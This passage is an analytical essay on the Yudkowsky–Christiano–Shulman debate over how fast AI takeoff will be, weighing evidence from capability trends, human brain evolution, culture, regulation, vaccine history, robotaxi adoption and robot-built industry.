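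The size of the acceleration depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Lewis compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, because the assumptions behind the scale determine how far apart its points are. A rise from 115 to 130 need not represent the same gain as a rise from 85 to 100, so a 90% increase in speed on such a scale does not mean that AI was really improving 90% faster. Stretching the scale smoothly can turn a gentle upward curve into a straight line, but it can't remove a sharp corner or a gap. Epoch AI tested how well several kinds of curve predicted results that it had not used to fit them. On the three measures where progress had sped up, a pair of separate straight lines did best. This makes it less likely, but not impossible, that the bend is only a product of the scale.

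### Kinks in programming and mathematics

Shulman had told Yudkowsky in 2021 that "huge kinks in loss graphs" for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate mathematics competition, would count in Yudkowsky's favour. The kinks would have to come from a local discovery with a much bigger effect than the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and not from larger inputs. Yudkowsky was surprised that Shulman thought this would distinguish their views, but agreed that such kinks were much more likely if his own view was right. He was not predicting them within three years, and expected them to become more likely as the end approached.

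Reasoning models are the best candidate so far for a development that changed the trend of AI progress. They improved especially fast at programming and mathematics, and in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition. They may have changed the trend more than the transformer did, since Christiano doubted that the transformer was very visible on a graph of translation quality over time.

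But the overall trends became less than twice as steep, which is hard to call a huge kink. The discovery also spread beyond one company. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's o1 led Epoch AI's index for just over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the steps between leaders were smaller than when GPT-4 led, as Christiano would expect of a crowded field. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expected growth to slow once the new kind of training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, which suggests that part of the speedup came from companies rapidly increasing their spending on it.

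The verdict also depends on which loss is meant. A graph of pretraining loss could stay smooth while a model went from failing the Putnam to nearly perfect marks, because models learn to reason only in later training. Shulman asked for kinks in performance on the problems themselves, which is the better test. By that test, the record since 2024 modestly supports Yudkowsky on how fast abilities can start to improve, and more strongly supports Christiano on how quickly rivals catch up.

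## What human evolution shows about sudden gains in intelligence

Human evolution is the one known case in which general intelligence arose. People and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six or seven million years ago and still share most of their biology, yet only people have built reactors and flown to the Moon. Yudkowsky wrote that chimps have at least 95% of the brain technology but not 10% of the environmental impact. He used this example more than any other, and Christiano's essay addressed it before the other arguments for a fast takeoff.

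### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's explanation was that evolution did not select chimps for usefulness. A chimp's survival depends little on inventing tools, doing science or passing on knowledge, so a few simple changes might make chimps much better at all of these. The traits that evolution selects for can also change quickly as a species' circumstances change. And evolution acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others even when the group gains enormously. Engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage, so he expected its usefulness to rise steadily.

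Yudkowsky agreed that aiming for general ability should change the curve of progress somewhat. But he argued that evolution selected humans for their ability to make handaxes, not to build nuclear plants, and that it adds only a few genes at a time. He concluded that some fairly small change to a chimp-like design must open up a great many subjects at once, so that you "move a bump and get a lump of capability".

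This is a good argument that such a change exists. It is weaker evidence for the claim Christiano denied, that AI developers will find the change only after years of building nearly worthless systems.

In November Yudkowsky tried to close this gap with an analogy. Someone investing in fast animals, he argued, would have put money into cheetahs, envied falcons, and ignored hominids, the human branch of the apes, until they were close to building cars. General intelligence might likewise attract little investment until very late, because a small amount of it can't beat a specialised machine. Christiano answered that the important date is when AI can replace the people who design robots, which may come well before it makes the best robot. Evolution has no counterpart to this, because no animal was designing cheetahs. He thought even a mediocre general AI would be very valuable for research,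 and on this point evolution gives Yudkowsky's argument little support.

### Why not elephants or dinosaurs

On 21 September Cotra asked Yudkowsky how much his forecast depended on the belief that brain size was not the main difference between chimps and humans. He said that if it was the main difference, "that's a pretty different world". Intelligence would be less frightening if evolution had simply added more of the same tissue, with predictable returns.

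Yudkowsky doubted that brain size was what mattered. The same amount of extra brain uses a smaller share of a large animal's energy, so if size were what mattered, dinosaurs should have become intelligent long before hominids existed. Elephants already have bigger brains than people, and should have needed only more connections between their neurons to become intelligent. He concluded that hominids had better algorithms, which got more intelligence out of each added neuron. Cotra had looked for a calculation of how fast brains should have grown under the size explanation, but had found only qualitative statements. Yudkowsky had no calculation to give her.

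Christiano guessed that the difference between chimps and humans was mainly brain size, or the number of neurons. He said that elephants need big brains to run big bodies, and that evolution doesn't make every improvement an animal could support. For example, birds are clever with small brains, but most animals haven't evolved brains like theirs. He also said that brain growth had accelerated in both primates and birds, so whatever made larger brains worthwhile must be older than the split between chimps and humans. Chimps are among the cleverest animals, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if this had nothing to do with what made humans, their closest relatives, exceptional. He thought elephants might have become highly intelligent within 100 million years if primates hadn't done so first.

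Yudkowsky and Christiano then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Yudkowsky said that 95% of what hominids had and dinosaurs lacked should already have been present in the last common ancestor of chimps and humans. Cotra observed that he had argued for a new algorithm somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not between chimps and humans. Yudkowsky replied that his model did not require a new algorithm between chimps and humans in the same way. He still expected many smaller genetic changes to brain circuits as hominid brains grew larger, though he was less sure of this.

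Christiano was open to the idea that human evolution included an improvement as large as the step from older language networks to the transformer, provided about ten like it had come earlier in evolution. Yudkowsky asked whether he would also accept 27 such improvements, with 243 before them. When Christiano said "sure", Yudkowsky wrote that he was again confused about what they disagreed on.

The next morning Cotra followed up with one of the best objections to Yudkowsky's use of the example. If the decisive innovation came before chimps, its counterpart in AI might be the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard way to train them. Both were decades old, so she asked why anyone should expect the breakthrough to lie in the future. Yudkowsky's next messages addressed other questions she had asked.

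But the size explanation is not entirely reassuring either, because even if evolution only made the brain bigger, an AI project could make an equivalent increase in about a year. A human brain is roughly three and a half times as big as a chimp's. In Davidson's model of takeoff, effective computing power had been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate a 3.5-fold increase takes between six and seven months. If training data has to grow in proportion to the network, the increase needed is about twelvefold, which takes 13 months.

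### Four standard deviations

Christiano said the gap between chimps and humans was roughly what one would expect from the effect of brain size on intelligence among people, plus modest adaptations for culture. He extrapolated that a chimp would be about four standard deviations below the human average, like a person with an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky called the comparison "blatantly false". He suspected that most people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains, not healthy small ones.

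Christiano didn't show his calculation, but figures Shulman gave that evening allow a rough reconstruction. Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4 after correction for measurement error, and cited a genetic correlation of 0.24. Suppose one standard deviation of brain volume among people is about 10%. A chimp's brain is then 13 standard deviations below the human average if each standard deviation divides the volume by 1.1, but only seven if each subtracts the same volume. Multiplying the number of standard deviations by the correlation gives the predicted gap in ability.

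| Correlation | Equal ratios | Equal volumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 5.3 | 2.9 |

This range includes Christiano's figure of four, but also very different figures. Hardly anyone has a brain even four standard deviations smaller than average, so nearly all the extrapolation lies beyond the data. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 also accounts for only 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Shulman attributed much of the rest to harmful mutations, attention, motivation and length of childhood. He thought this was compatible with machine learning, where model size, experience and what the system is rewarded for all matter, but said the evidence was not conclusive.

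### Neurons in rodents, primates and elephants

Shulman suggested that primates had gained better hardware. In most mammals, neurons get bigger or sparser as brains grow, so brain mass rises faster than the number of neurons. By his figures, brain mass is proportional to the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. A rodent would therefore need a brain about 40 times as heavy to have ten times as many neurons, while a primate would need one only about 13 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and that of a capybara, a giant rodent, weighs 76 grams, but the capuchin has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex, the brain's outer layer. Signals also travel shorter distances in denser brains.

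Most of his numbers match published counts. The cortex exponents below come from *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*. The whole-brain exponent, which is for rodents and rabbits together, comes from *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*. The elephant's neuron count comes from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014).

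| | Shulman | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Rodents, whole brain (exponent) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Rodents, cortex (exponent) | 1.7 | 1.65 |
| Primates, cortex (exponent) | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Elephant neurons in the cerebellum | 98% | 97.5% |
| Human cortical neurons for each elephant one | 3 | 2.9 |

Neuron counts by brain region largely answer Yudkowsky's question about elephants. Of an African elephant's 257 billion neurons, 251 billion are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Shulman thought these neurons might control the trunk, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues also suggest a link with sensing and movement. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* puts the cerebellum's share of neurons at 82% in hoofed mammals. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that the elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons in twice the volume of ours, and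 describes elephants as less able than chimps at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors.

The human neuron count is less certain than the table suggests. The usual figure is 16 billion cortical neurons, but *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. People therefore have about two to four times as many as elephants. Within each study, individuals' counts differed by 100% or more. Brain volume varies much less, so its correlation with ability may be weak evidence of how the number of neurons affects ability.

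Economical packing of neurons can't be the whole explanation, either. The afrotherian study reports an exponent of about 1.0 for insectivores, such as shrews and moles, which means their brains also gain neurons about as fast as they gain mass, yet those brains stayed tiny. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* argues that many mammals still follow the scaling rules of their early ancestors, while some lineages departed from them. Primates did so tens of millions of years before humans appeared, which strengthens Cotra's objection if that change mattered.

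Elephant evolution counts against Christiano's claim that rapidly accelerating brain growth was not really seen outside primates and birds. According to *Aging*, a review of what elephants can teach us about growing old, brain size relative to body size rose tenfold as the elephant's lineage evolved, to about twice that expected for an average mammal of its weight.

Shulman also tried to explain why intelligence might be worth less to large animals. He said its correlation with success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, but more like 0.2 for simple manual jobs. For an animal without hands it might be 0.05 to 0.1, making the benefit perhaps four to ten times smaller. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person. Energy use rises with weight to the power of two-thirds or three-quarters, so the elephant uses about 12 to 16 times as much energy, and the same amount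 of extra brain tissue would take a correspondingly smaller share of it. On these figures, the energy share still shrinks by more than the benefit does. Dinosaurs are easier to explain, because if they were cold-blooded they used about a tenth as much energy as a mammal of the same size. Shulman told Yudkowsky that he had shared his concern about evolution and still did not find these explanations fully satisfying.

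### Differences between people

Yudkowsky argued that gradualism fails for people like Steve Jobs, and he used himself as a second example. He had spent years writing essays because he believed that, if he existed, there must be many young people who could become like him with some help. He considered the attempt largely a failure. He thought this was because becoming such a person requires passing several thresholds at once, so even among eight billion people, few are similar to the most unusual ones.

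Shulman thought ordinary statistics could explain this. If a job requires someone in the top 1% for each of five unrelated traits, only one person in 10 billion qualifies, so the world might not contain one. If the top 10% is good enough, about 80,000 people qualify. Each trait varies smoothly, yet the best candidate may have no close rival. Large markets then turn a modest lead in ability into a huge one in income. An AI project that needed five rare things at once could also have no close rival, but a company, unlike a person, can combine the strengths of five specialists.

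A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay had raised a harder case, the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was roughly ordinary in size but who was far better than most people at inventing things. Christiano conceded that his answer about chimps was weaker here, since evolution had come closer to selecting humans for technical ability. He said the lesson depends on where human variation comes from. If much of it comes from harmful mutations, as Shulman believed, von Neumann may have had fewer of them, and we can learn little from his example about how much a new design could achieve.

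### Culture

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who joined the group conversation, summarized the disagreement on 28 September. One side thinks that hominids stumbled on a core of general reasoning. The other thinks that their brains reached a threshold at which culture could accumulate, and that "it was culture that built those spaceships". Christiano applied his crossover argument to biology. He guessed that humans were clever enough to foom, or rapidly gain capability, over a few hundred thousand years, about as long as evolution needed to improve their minds significantly. If they had been slower, a smarter successor would have overtaken them.

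*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by Ngo, had already examined why other animals never developed much culture. Ngo gave a 45% probability to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution did not directly select for it. For instance, language needs both a speaker and a listener, so the first animal with a talent for it gains nothing. He gave 40% to the possibility that culture isn't very useful until a species is already clever and sociable, and 15% to the possibility that culture is too complex for other animals to acquire.

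The 40% explanation allows a sudden gain without a sudden change in the brain. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for 1/(1 − p) learners on average, which is 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. Small improvements in copying therefore make knowledge survive much longer, which gives other people more time to build on it.

Ngo also doubted that engineers would avoid missing improvements as evolution had, and gave only a 30% chance that they would continually pursue every simple and powerful change. AI researchers had neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of the detailed design to the training process. GPT-3's makers trained it to predict text and hoped that wider skills would follow, much as evolution selected humans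 for skills such as making handaxes and they later proved able to do physics. An insight that multiplies the value of computing power also produces a bigger jump if it is found late, when computers are much faster.

One reader combined Ngo's figures, 50% for simple changes that would give chimps culture and 30% for engineers finding such changes, and got an 85% chance that Christiano's reply fails. Ngo, who had changed his mind only slightly, answered that this rebutted a rebuttal of one piece of support for fast takeoff, and that confidence should fall at each level. Another reader objected that engineers don't need to be cleverer than evolution, because they will keep judging AI by its usefulness however clumsily they search. That objection is sound for improvements that immediately make systems a little more useful, but not for ones that help only in combination.

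The cultural account has support outside the debate. Henrich, in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, argues that genes and culture have driven each other's evolution for over a million years. If so, AI starts from a different position, because language models train on humanity's written record from the beginning, while chimps had little culture to learn from and so little reason to get better at learning it. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses a similar difference to argue that human history gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it, whereas AI developers already carry knowledge from one system to the next.

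*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against this inference. The fact that modern children absorb knowledge far better than young chimps doesn't show that this ability set off the change. Chihuahuas also differ greatly from wolves, but nobody explains chihuahuas by a reserve of loyalty in their ancestors. Another reason for caution is that an AI can pass on a skill by copying its own software exactly, so the skill need never be lost between learners. Access to human culture may remove one source of sudden progress, while AI systems that learn from each other's discoveries may create another.

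### How far one example can go

Christiano's argument implies a limit on how much human evolution can support the sudden view. Let q be the probability that evolution would produce a jump because what it selects for changed, even if intelligence improves smoothly when somebody works on it directly. The jump then multiplies the odds of a sudden takeoff by at most 1/q. Someone who starts with a 20% chance of a sudden takeoff should go no higher than 33% if q is a half, but could reach 83% if q is one in twenty. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward facts often deserve low starting probabilities. But breeders and engineers regularly see neglected traits improve quickly once someone selects for them, so Christiano's explanation was not invented only for this case, and a q of one in twenty seems too low.

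Human evolution is even weaker evidence about speed. If the six million years since the split from chimps correspond to ten years of AI research, the 300,000 years of our own species correspond to six months, and the 10,000 years since farming began to six days. Biology doesn't determine which of these periods is the right comparison. Also, the first species to wonder about its origins will always find itself far ahead of the others, however smoothly its intelligence grew.

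The language models of 2026 give more direct evidence than human evolution does on what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about. They are uneven and in some respects still less capable than people, but AI companies use them throughout their research. This shows that partly general minds can be very useful when people build them to be. The history of chimpanzees could not have shown this, because nobody built chimpanzees to be useful. The human example is still a good reason to believe that a modest change in design or scale can have enormous effects, and so to assign a substantial probability to a jump beyond current systems.

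## Shulman's case that the economy has room for AI

AI that is useful early will change the economy early only if companies adopt it and governments let them. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected neither to happen on a large scale. A week later, Carl Shulman rejected what he called the story that "regulation strangles all big GDP boosts". He went through official figures for American output by industry, looking for work that AI could take over under existing law.

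### The sectors

| Sector | Shulman's rough size | Why he thought regulation would not block AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | Robotic factories are legal, and new factories can go to friendly places |
| Warehouses | Hundreds of billions | Few rules apply, and Amazon already uses many robots |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Regulators had allowed Tesla's Autopilot and were keen on cars as safe as human drivers |
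| Restaurants, shops and hotels | About a trillion | The law mostly lets machines take orders and track stock |
| Software | Nearly half a trillion | Almost no rules cover how companies write it |
| Finance | Over a trillion | AI could help with sales and management |
| Sales and marketing | "Big" | Few rules apply |
| Medicine and law | No figure | A licensed person can pass on the machine's advice |
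| Construction | Hundreds of billions | Builders could do permitted work more efficiently |

Shulman thought the technology was the real limit in several of these sectors. Tesla, for instance, had wanted more fully automated factories, but robots could not do enough of the tasks cheaply.

The list shows that there is plenty of work AI could legally do, but not that this work would double the economy. If "trillions" means two trillion and "hundreds of billions" means three hundred billion, the sectors with figures add up to about $5.4 trillion, a little under a quarter of American output at the time. If AI halved the cost of everything in a quarter of the economy, it would free an eighth of the country's workers and equipment. Putting them to equally productive use elsewhere would raise output by about 14%, an extraordinary boom but far short of a doubling.

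Shulman's claim about doubling concerned more capable systems. He thought "legions of super charismatic AI chatbots", which could sell things, coach manual workers and do much of the other work on his list, would more than double GDP. He expected this even if industries that AI couldn't improve took up a growing share of spending, as economists have often seen happen.

Yudkowsky objected that a tenfold fall in Amazon's warehouse costs wouldn't let it ship ten times as much. Shulman answered that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had a lot of market share to take. His answer works well for Amazon but poorly for the economy as a whole, because sales that Amazon takes from other shops add little to total output.

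His point about licensed professions also has a limit. If a doctor must still spend a fifth of the usual time checking the machine's advice, the doctor can see at most five times as many patients. That would still be a huge gain, and it would require no change in the law.

### Value that leaks out early

When Yudkowsky asked what would convince Shulman that he was living in Yudkowsky's sort of world, Shulman replied, "You may be confusing my views and Paul's." Shulman expected human-level AI to set off an intelligence explosion within a year. But he thought AI would produce "tons of economic value" before then, because AI that was worse than people at general reasoning would have other advantages, such as vast experience.

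He also expected AI's economic effect to grow faster than its abilities. Later systems could manage their own introduction into companies and would depend less on people to do the remaining work. Automating half of a job at most doubles a person's output, while automating 99% of it can multiply output a hundredfold.

This makes Shulman's forecast harder to tell apart from Yudkowsky's. If AI went from doing half of most jobs to doing 99% within two years, nearly all of the economic gain would come near the end of that period. Shulman added that AI this capable would be extremely valuable in AI research, so a lot of it would go there instead of into shops and factories, which would also delay the gain. He thought the weaknesses that kept AI from taking over research completely would hold it back in other industries too, to varying degrees.

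Cotra later came to worry about much the same thing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, she describes a world where companies use AI almost exclusively to build better AI, and outsiders feel the effects late and suddenly. Narayanan expects the effects outside AI companies to be gradual whatever happens inside them, because he thinks AI has to learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations, where mistakes can have serious consequences. He agrees that his view would change substantially if companies were quickly letting their own AI systems make broad decisions, including how to spend large sums.

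### The missing teaspoons of disaster

Yudkowsky applied Shulman's reasoning to early 2020, before anybody had a Covid-19 vaccine, and thought it would have produced an optimistic forecast. On this reasoning, the world has many regulators, so some would surely let companies build factories for mRNA vaccines, the new type that Moderna and Pfizer later made, well before American regulators approved them. Individuals and a few countries such as Israel would pay high prices for early doses. Their experience would show that the vaccines worked, and other rich countries would stop waiting for each other.

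Yudkowsky complained that Shulman's description of the economy was a list of optimistic ingredients, and that Shulman didn't say "how many teaspoons of disaster to add". He asked for a concrete scenario that included the kinds of failure found in history books. One of his examples was that no city had used fences and electronic gates to make room for robotic cars that worked 99% of the time.

Shulman replied that figures for past growth already include "a normal rate of insanity and screwups". New technologies had raised output despite them, and AI would still be a much bigger technology "after a historically typical haircut". The failures he named included poor decisions about AI safety and a backlash against AI driven by anger at social media.

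The haircut argument assumes that obstruction blocks a roughly constant share of what a technology could achieve. If AI could add 50 percentage points to annual growth and obstruction blocked four-fifths of that, growth would still rise by 10 points. But that share might increase with the size of the change. Legislators may ignore a technology while it is a curiosity and restrict it once it threatens a million jobs. Past growth figures can't settle this, because no past technology threatened to do everybody's job at once.

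### What happened with the vaccines

Shulman said pharmaceuticals were among the most heavily regulated tenth of industries, and so a poor guide to the rest. He had lost an even bet that the United States would control the pandemic under Trump, but won one that vaccines would be approved and deployed faster than ever before.

He was right about the speed for new vaccines. The previous record from sampling a virus to approving a vaccine was four years, for mumps in the 1960s, according to *An analysis of fatal adverse conditions in temporal association of COVID-19 vaccination*. New versions of flu vaccine have come faster. In 1957 manufacturers received a new strain in May, and Britain had a vaccine in October.

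Part of the forecast that Yudkowsky offered as a parody also came true. King (2024), in *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*, counts ten vaccines that at least one regulator had authorised by the end of 2020. The first four, all Chinese, received authorisation on 22 July. Companies began commercial production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. In September the United Arab Emirates approved a vaccine from the Chinese company Sinopharm for front-line workers (McGregor, 2020, *China’s controversial emergency-use program for COVID vaccines is going global*).

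The mRNA vaccines fit Yudkowsky's pessimism better. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, and the first volunteer received it 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The United States authorised it on 18 December. Of the 340 days between design and authorisation, 277 came after the first injection, so a machine that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little of that time. No regulator authorised either mRNA vaccine before December, so no government took the shortcut in Yudkowsky's story.

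But a shortage of manufacturing capacity also held vaccines back. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the American vaccine programme, found that companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, against a goal of 300 million. They lacked factories, supplies and trained staff, and one plant was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive in a week. King found that 27 of the 32 vaccines authorised by the end of 2021 had little effect on the pandemic. The five that mattered came from companies that could quickly make them in enormous quantities. Two of those five were among the Chinese vaccines of July 2020, so early permission did matter when the manufacturer could make enough doses.

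Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that capacity for another billion vaccine courses a year would bring benefits of $576 to $989 per course, depending on how soon it was ready. Manufacturers were getting $6 to $40 per course, so they received at most 7% of the value of an extra course, and possibly less than 1%. Governments could have paid for the difference, but they spent perhaps $20 billion on vaccines, compared with trillions on support for the economy, according to Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), a post by one of the economists involved.

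The most important difference between vaccines and most of Shulman's sectors is how much of the benefit the producer keeps. Political pressure held vaccine prices far below what the doses were worth to society, so nobody had enough reason to build factories early. A company that automates its own warehouse, by contrast, keeps the savings. The vaccine record therefore supports Yudkowsky where the benefits of AI go mostly to the public, as with medical research, but is much weaker evidence about software or logistics.

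### The sectors five years later

Law has hardly affected the adoption of AI in software, as Shulman predicted. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and about half of the professionals used them every day. Adoption has been far faster than in the economy as a whole. The main limit is now reliability, since even OpenAI's agents fail often enough that people have to check and repair their work.

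**Driverless cars.** In 2021 the technology limited the use of driverless cars, and Shulman noted that Waymo, Google's sister company, did not yet seem to match human drivers. Waymo has since analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Regulators have mostly approved robotaxis, but slowly. In November 2025 Waymo began the first driverless freeway rides in the United States, in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). That month California's Department of Motor Vehicles also let the company expand across much more of the state. CBS News reported that Waymo was giving over a million rides a month in the Bay Area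 and Los Angeles County, and hoped to open in San Diego in mid-2026.

Waymo still needed a second regulator, the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to approve its passenger safety plan for the larger area. The plan, dated January 2026, is in Waymo's application, *Advice Letter 0004*. The commission accepted it on 14 August, nearly nine months after the first approval (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Waymo spent some of that time preparing the application.

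California also rewrote its rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. The new rules tighten enforcement but allow driverless lorries, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls this the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless cars in 2018.

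On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year but continued on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

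The ban is a legal limit, but the cars' mistakes prompted it. The technology handles most journeys but still fails in unusual situations, where regulators and the public are least forgiving. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic in expecting the world to end some years before regulators approved a true self-driving car, but he was closer on the economic effect. Waymo gives a little over half a million rides a week. If each brings in $20, that is around $500 million a year, well under 1% of a sector that Shulman valued in the hundreds of billions.

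**Translation.** Yudkowsky named "universal translators that finally work" as one of the likelier places for growth to speed up. Shulman thought they would create hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year, for example by making it easier to hire people abroad. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu had already found in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019) that a better translation system on eBay raised exports there by about 11%.

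Language models now translate well between the world's major languages, so technology is no longer the main limit on translation for ordinary business. Yudkowsky had said he wouldn't be shocked if people used AI translation widely, but would be much more impressed if it let more people move for work and raised world output. World growth has not changed, and visa rules still limit the larger gains from migration, as he expected. Gains from trade and remote work depend more on how quickly companies change their habits.

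**Customer service.** Yudkowsky's model of the future allowed for companies replacing customer service "they already hated" with chatbots, even though quality would fall further. Something like this happened at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In early 2024 it said that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats and doing the work of 700 people. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had hurt quality, and the company began hiring people again.

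AI that helps staff has a better record. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). Those with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. No law prevented the use of AI in either case. Klarna was limited by how well the technology handled difficult customers. Both examples involve systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

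The clearest case of growing political resistance is opposition to the data centres that AI needs. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and the industry won only one vote, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and pollution. This looks very like the opposition to new housing that Yudkowsky had in mind, and it suggests that obstruction can grow along with the technology. But each vote binds only one locality. A developer can build a data centre in another state or country, whereas somebody who wants a flat in San Francisco needs it built there. Unless the votes spread much further, they will mostly move construction rather than stop it.

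### Robots that build robots

In two later interviews, Shulman described what would happen to physical industry after AI had automated research. In the first, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* from June 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks how software on servers could change the physical world. Shulman begins his answer with the car industry, which makes over 60 million vehicles a year. If it built the same weight of human-sized robots instead, it could make about a billion a year. The existing robot industry makes a few hundred thousand.

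At first, people would do the physical work for the AI. Someone with no training could wear a headset while an AI watched through its camera and explained each movement. Within a year, Shulman thought, the new robots would be able to do more physical work than all human workers. The robots and factories would then double their own number every few months.

He based that figure on costs. An industrial robot costs about $50,000. If AI controlled it well enough for it to work around the clock like a very good factory worker, it could produce perhaps $200,000 of value a year and pay for itself in three months. Doubling all of industry in one year makes this harder, because a factory that would normally be used for ten years has to earn back its cost in one, which raises capital costs about tenfold. Shulman expected mass production, better designs and no longer having to pay wages to lower costs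 by about as much.

Shulman applies similar reasoning to chips and energy in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours.

| Item | Shulman's starting point | What he inferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Costs $30,000 and could do work worth $100 an hour | Pays for itself in 300 hours |
| Industrial robot | Costs $50,000 to $100,000 and could replace several workers | Pays for itself in well under a year |
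| Solar panel | Returns the energy used to make it in about eight months at the best sites | About one month after a further tenfold improvement |

These are mostly payback times, which differ from doubling times. The chip earns $100 an hour only while skilled labour is scarce. Once there are billions of such chips, the price of their work will collapse, though the work will be just as useful. Shulman acknowledged to Patel that financial and physical returns would diverge. He said that what mattered was how long the machines took to make their own replacements, which he estimated much more loosely.

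Industry also can't keep doubling faster than its slowest essential input. Chips that pay for themselves in two weeks are of little help if a new chip factory takes three years to build. Shulman replied that buyers could afford the waste of building chip factories for a short period of production. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about $70 billion in revenue in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that full value in one year, it would have to charge roughly 2.4 times as much, which buyers would gladly pay if each chip replaced a skilled worker. This shows that buyers could afford the factories, but not that anyone could build them in months.

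Shulman cited living things as evidence that fast copying is physically possible. Some bacteria that live on sunlight double in a day or less, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms copy themselves more slowly, and an industrial economy is more complicated than a fly. Shulman accepted this pattern but attributed much of it to the difficulty of finding food. Farmed chickens with unlimited feed grow very large in six weeks. People also have to learn everything afresh, while an AI's knowledge can be copied into each new machine. Neither point addresses the number of different parts and materials that an industrial economy needs, which is the more serious complication.

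Wiblin also asked why growth wasn't already rising if all this was coming. Shulman said that computers had done only a small share of the economy's tasks, so shortages of everything else soon limited the benefit of more computing. He estimated that doubling computing had historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expected the increase to approach a full doubling or more as AI became able to replace people. This prediction is measurable, and it explains why flat growth today is weak evidence against him.

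Shulman now argued that competition between countries would keep regulation from stopping the new factories. If the United States refused them, he thought a country like the United Arab Emirates would accept them and multiply its income a hundredfold. Wiblin raised nuclear power, which many countries have regulated almost out of existence. Shulman answered that France can't supply the whole world with cheap electricity, and no country lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors. Robots could build more robots and spread from one permissive country to the rest of the world, and governments that refused them would risk military defeat. Nuclear weapons did offer a military advantage, and all the major powers either built them or relied on an ally that had.

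The argument is convincing about governments that can see the danger of falling behind. But it concerns a stage that begins only after AI has taken over most research, when Shulman thought software would be doubling in ability every few months or faster. Christiano's position required rapid growth to start years earlier, with weaker systems. The comparison with nuclear weapons fits that period much less well, because a country that is slow to allow driverless taxis in 2026 loses some convenience and some lives but does not become open to conquest by a rival.

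## The search for predictions on which they differed, and how those predictions fared

Christiano wanted to settle the argument sooner than Shulman's self-copying factories could, mainly because Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and similar events had surprised people who reasoned like Christiano. Christiano replied that anyone who says this must be making predictions of their own. Besides the bet on 10% growth, the two considered five bets in September 2021 and agreed on none of the five.

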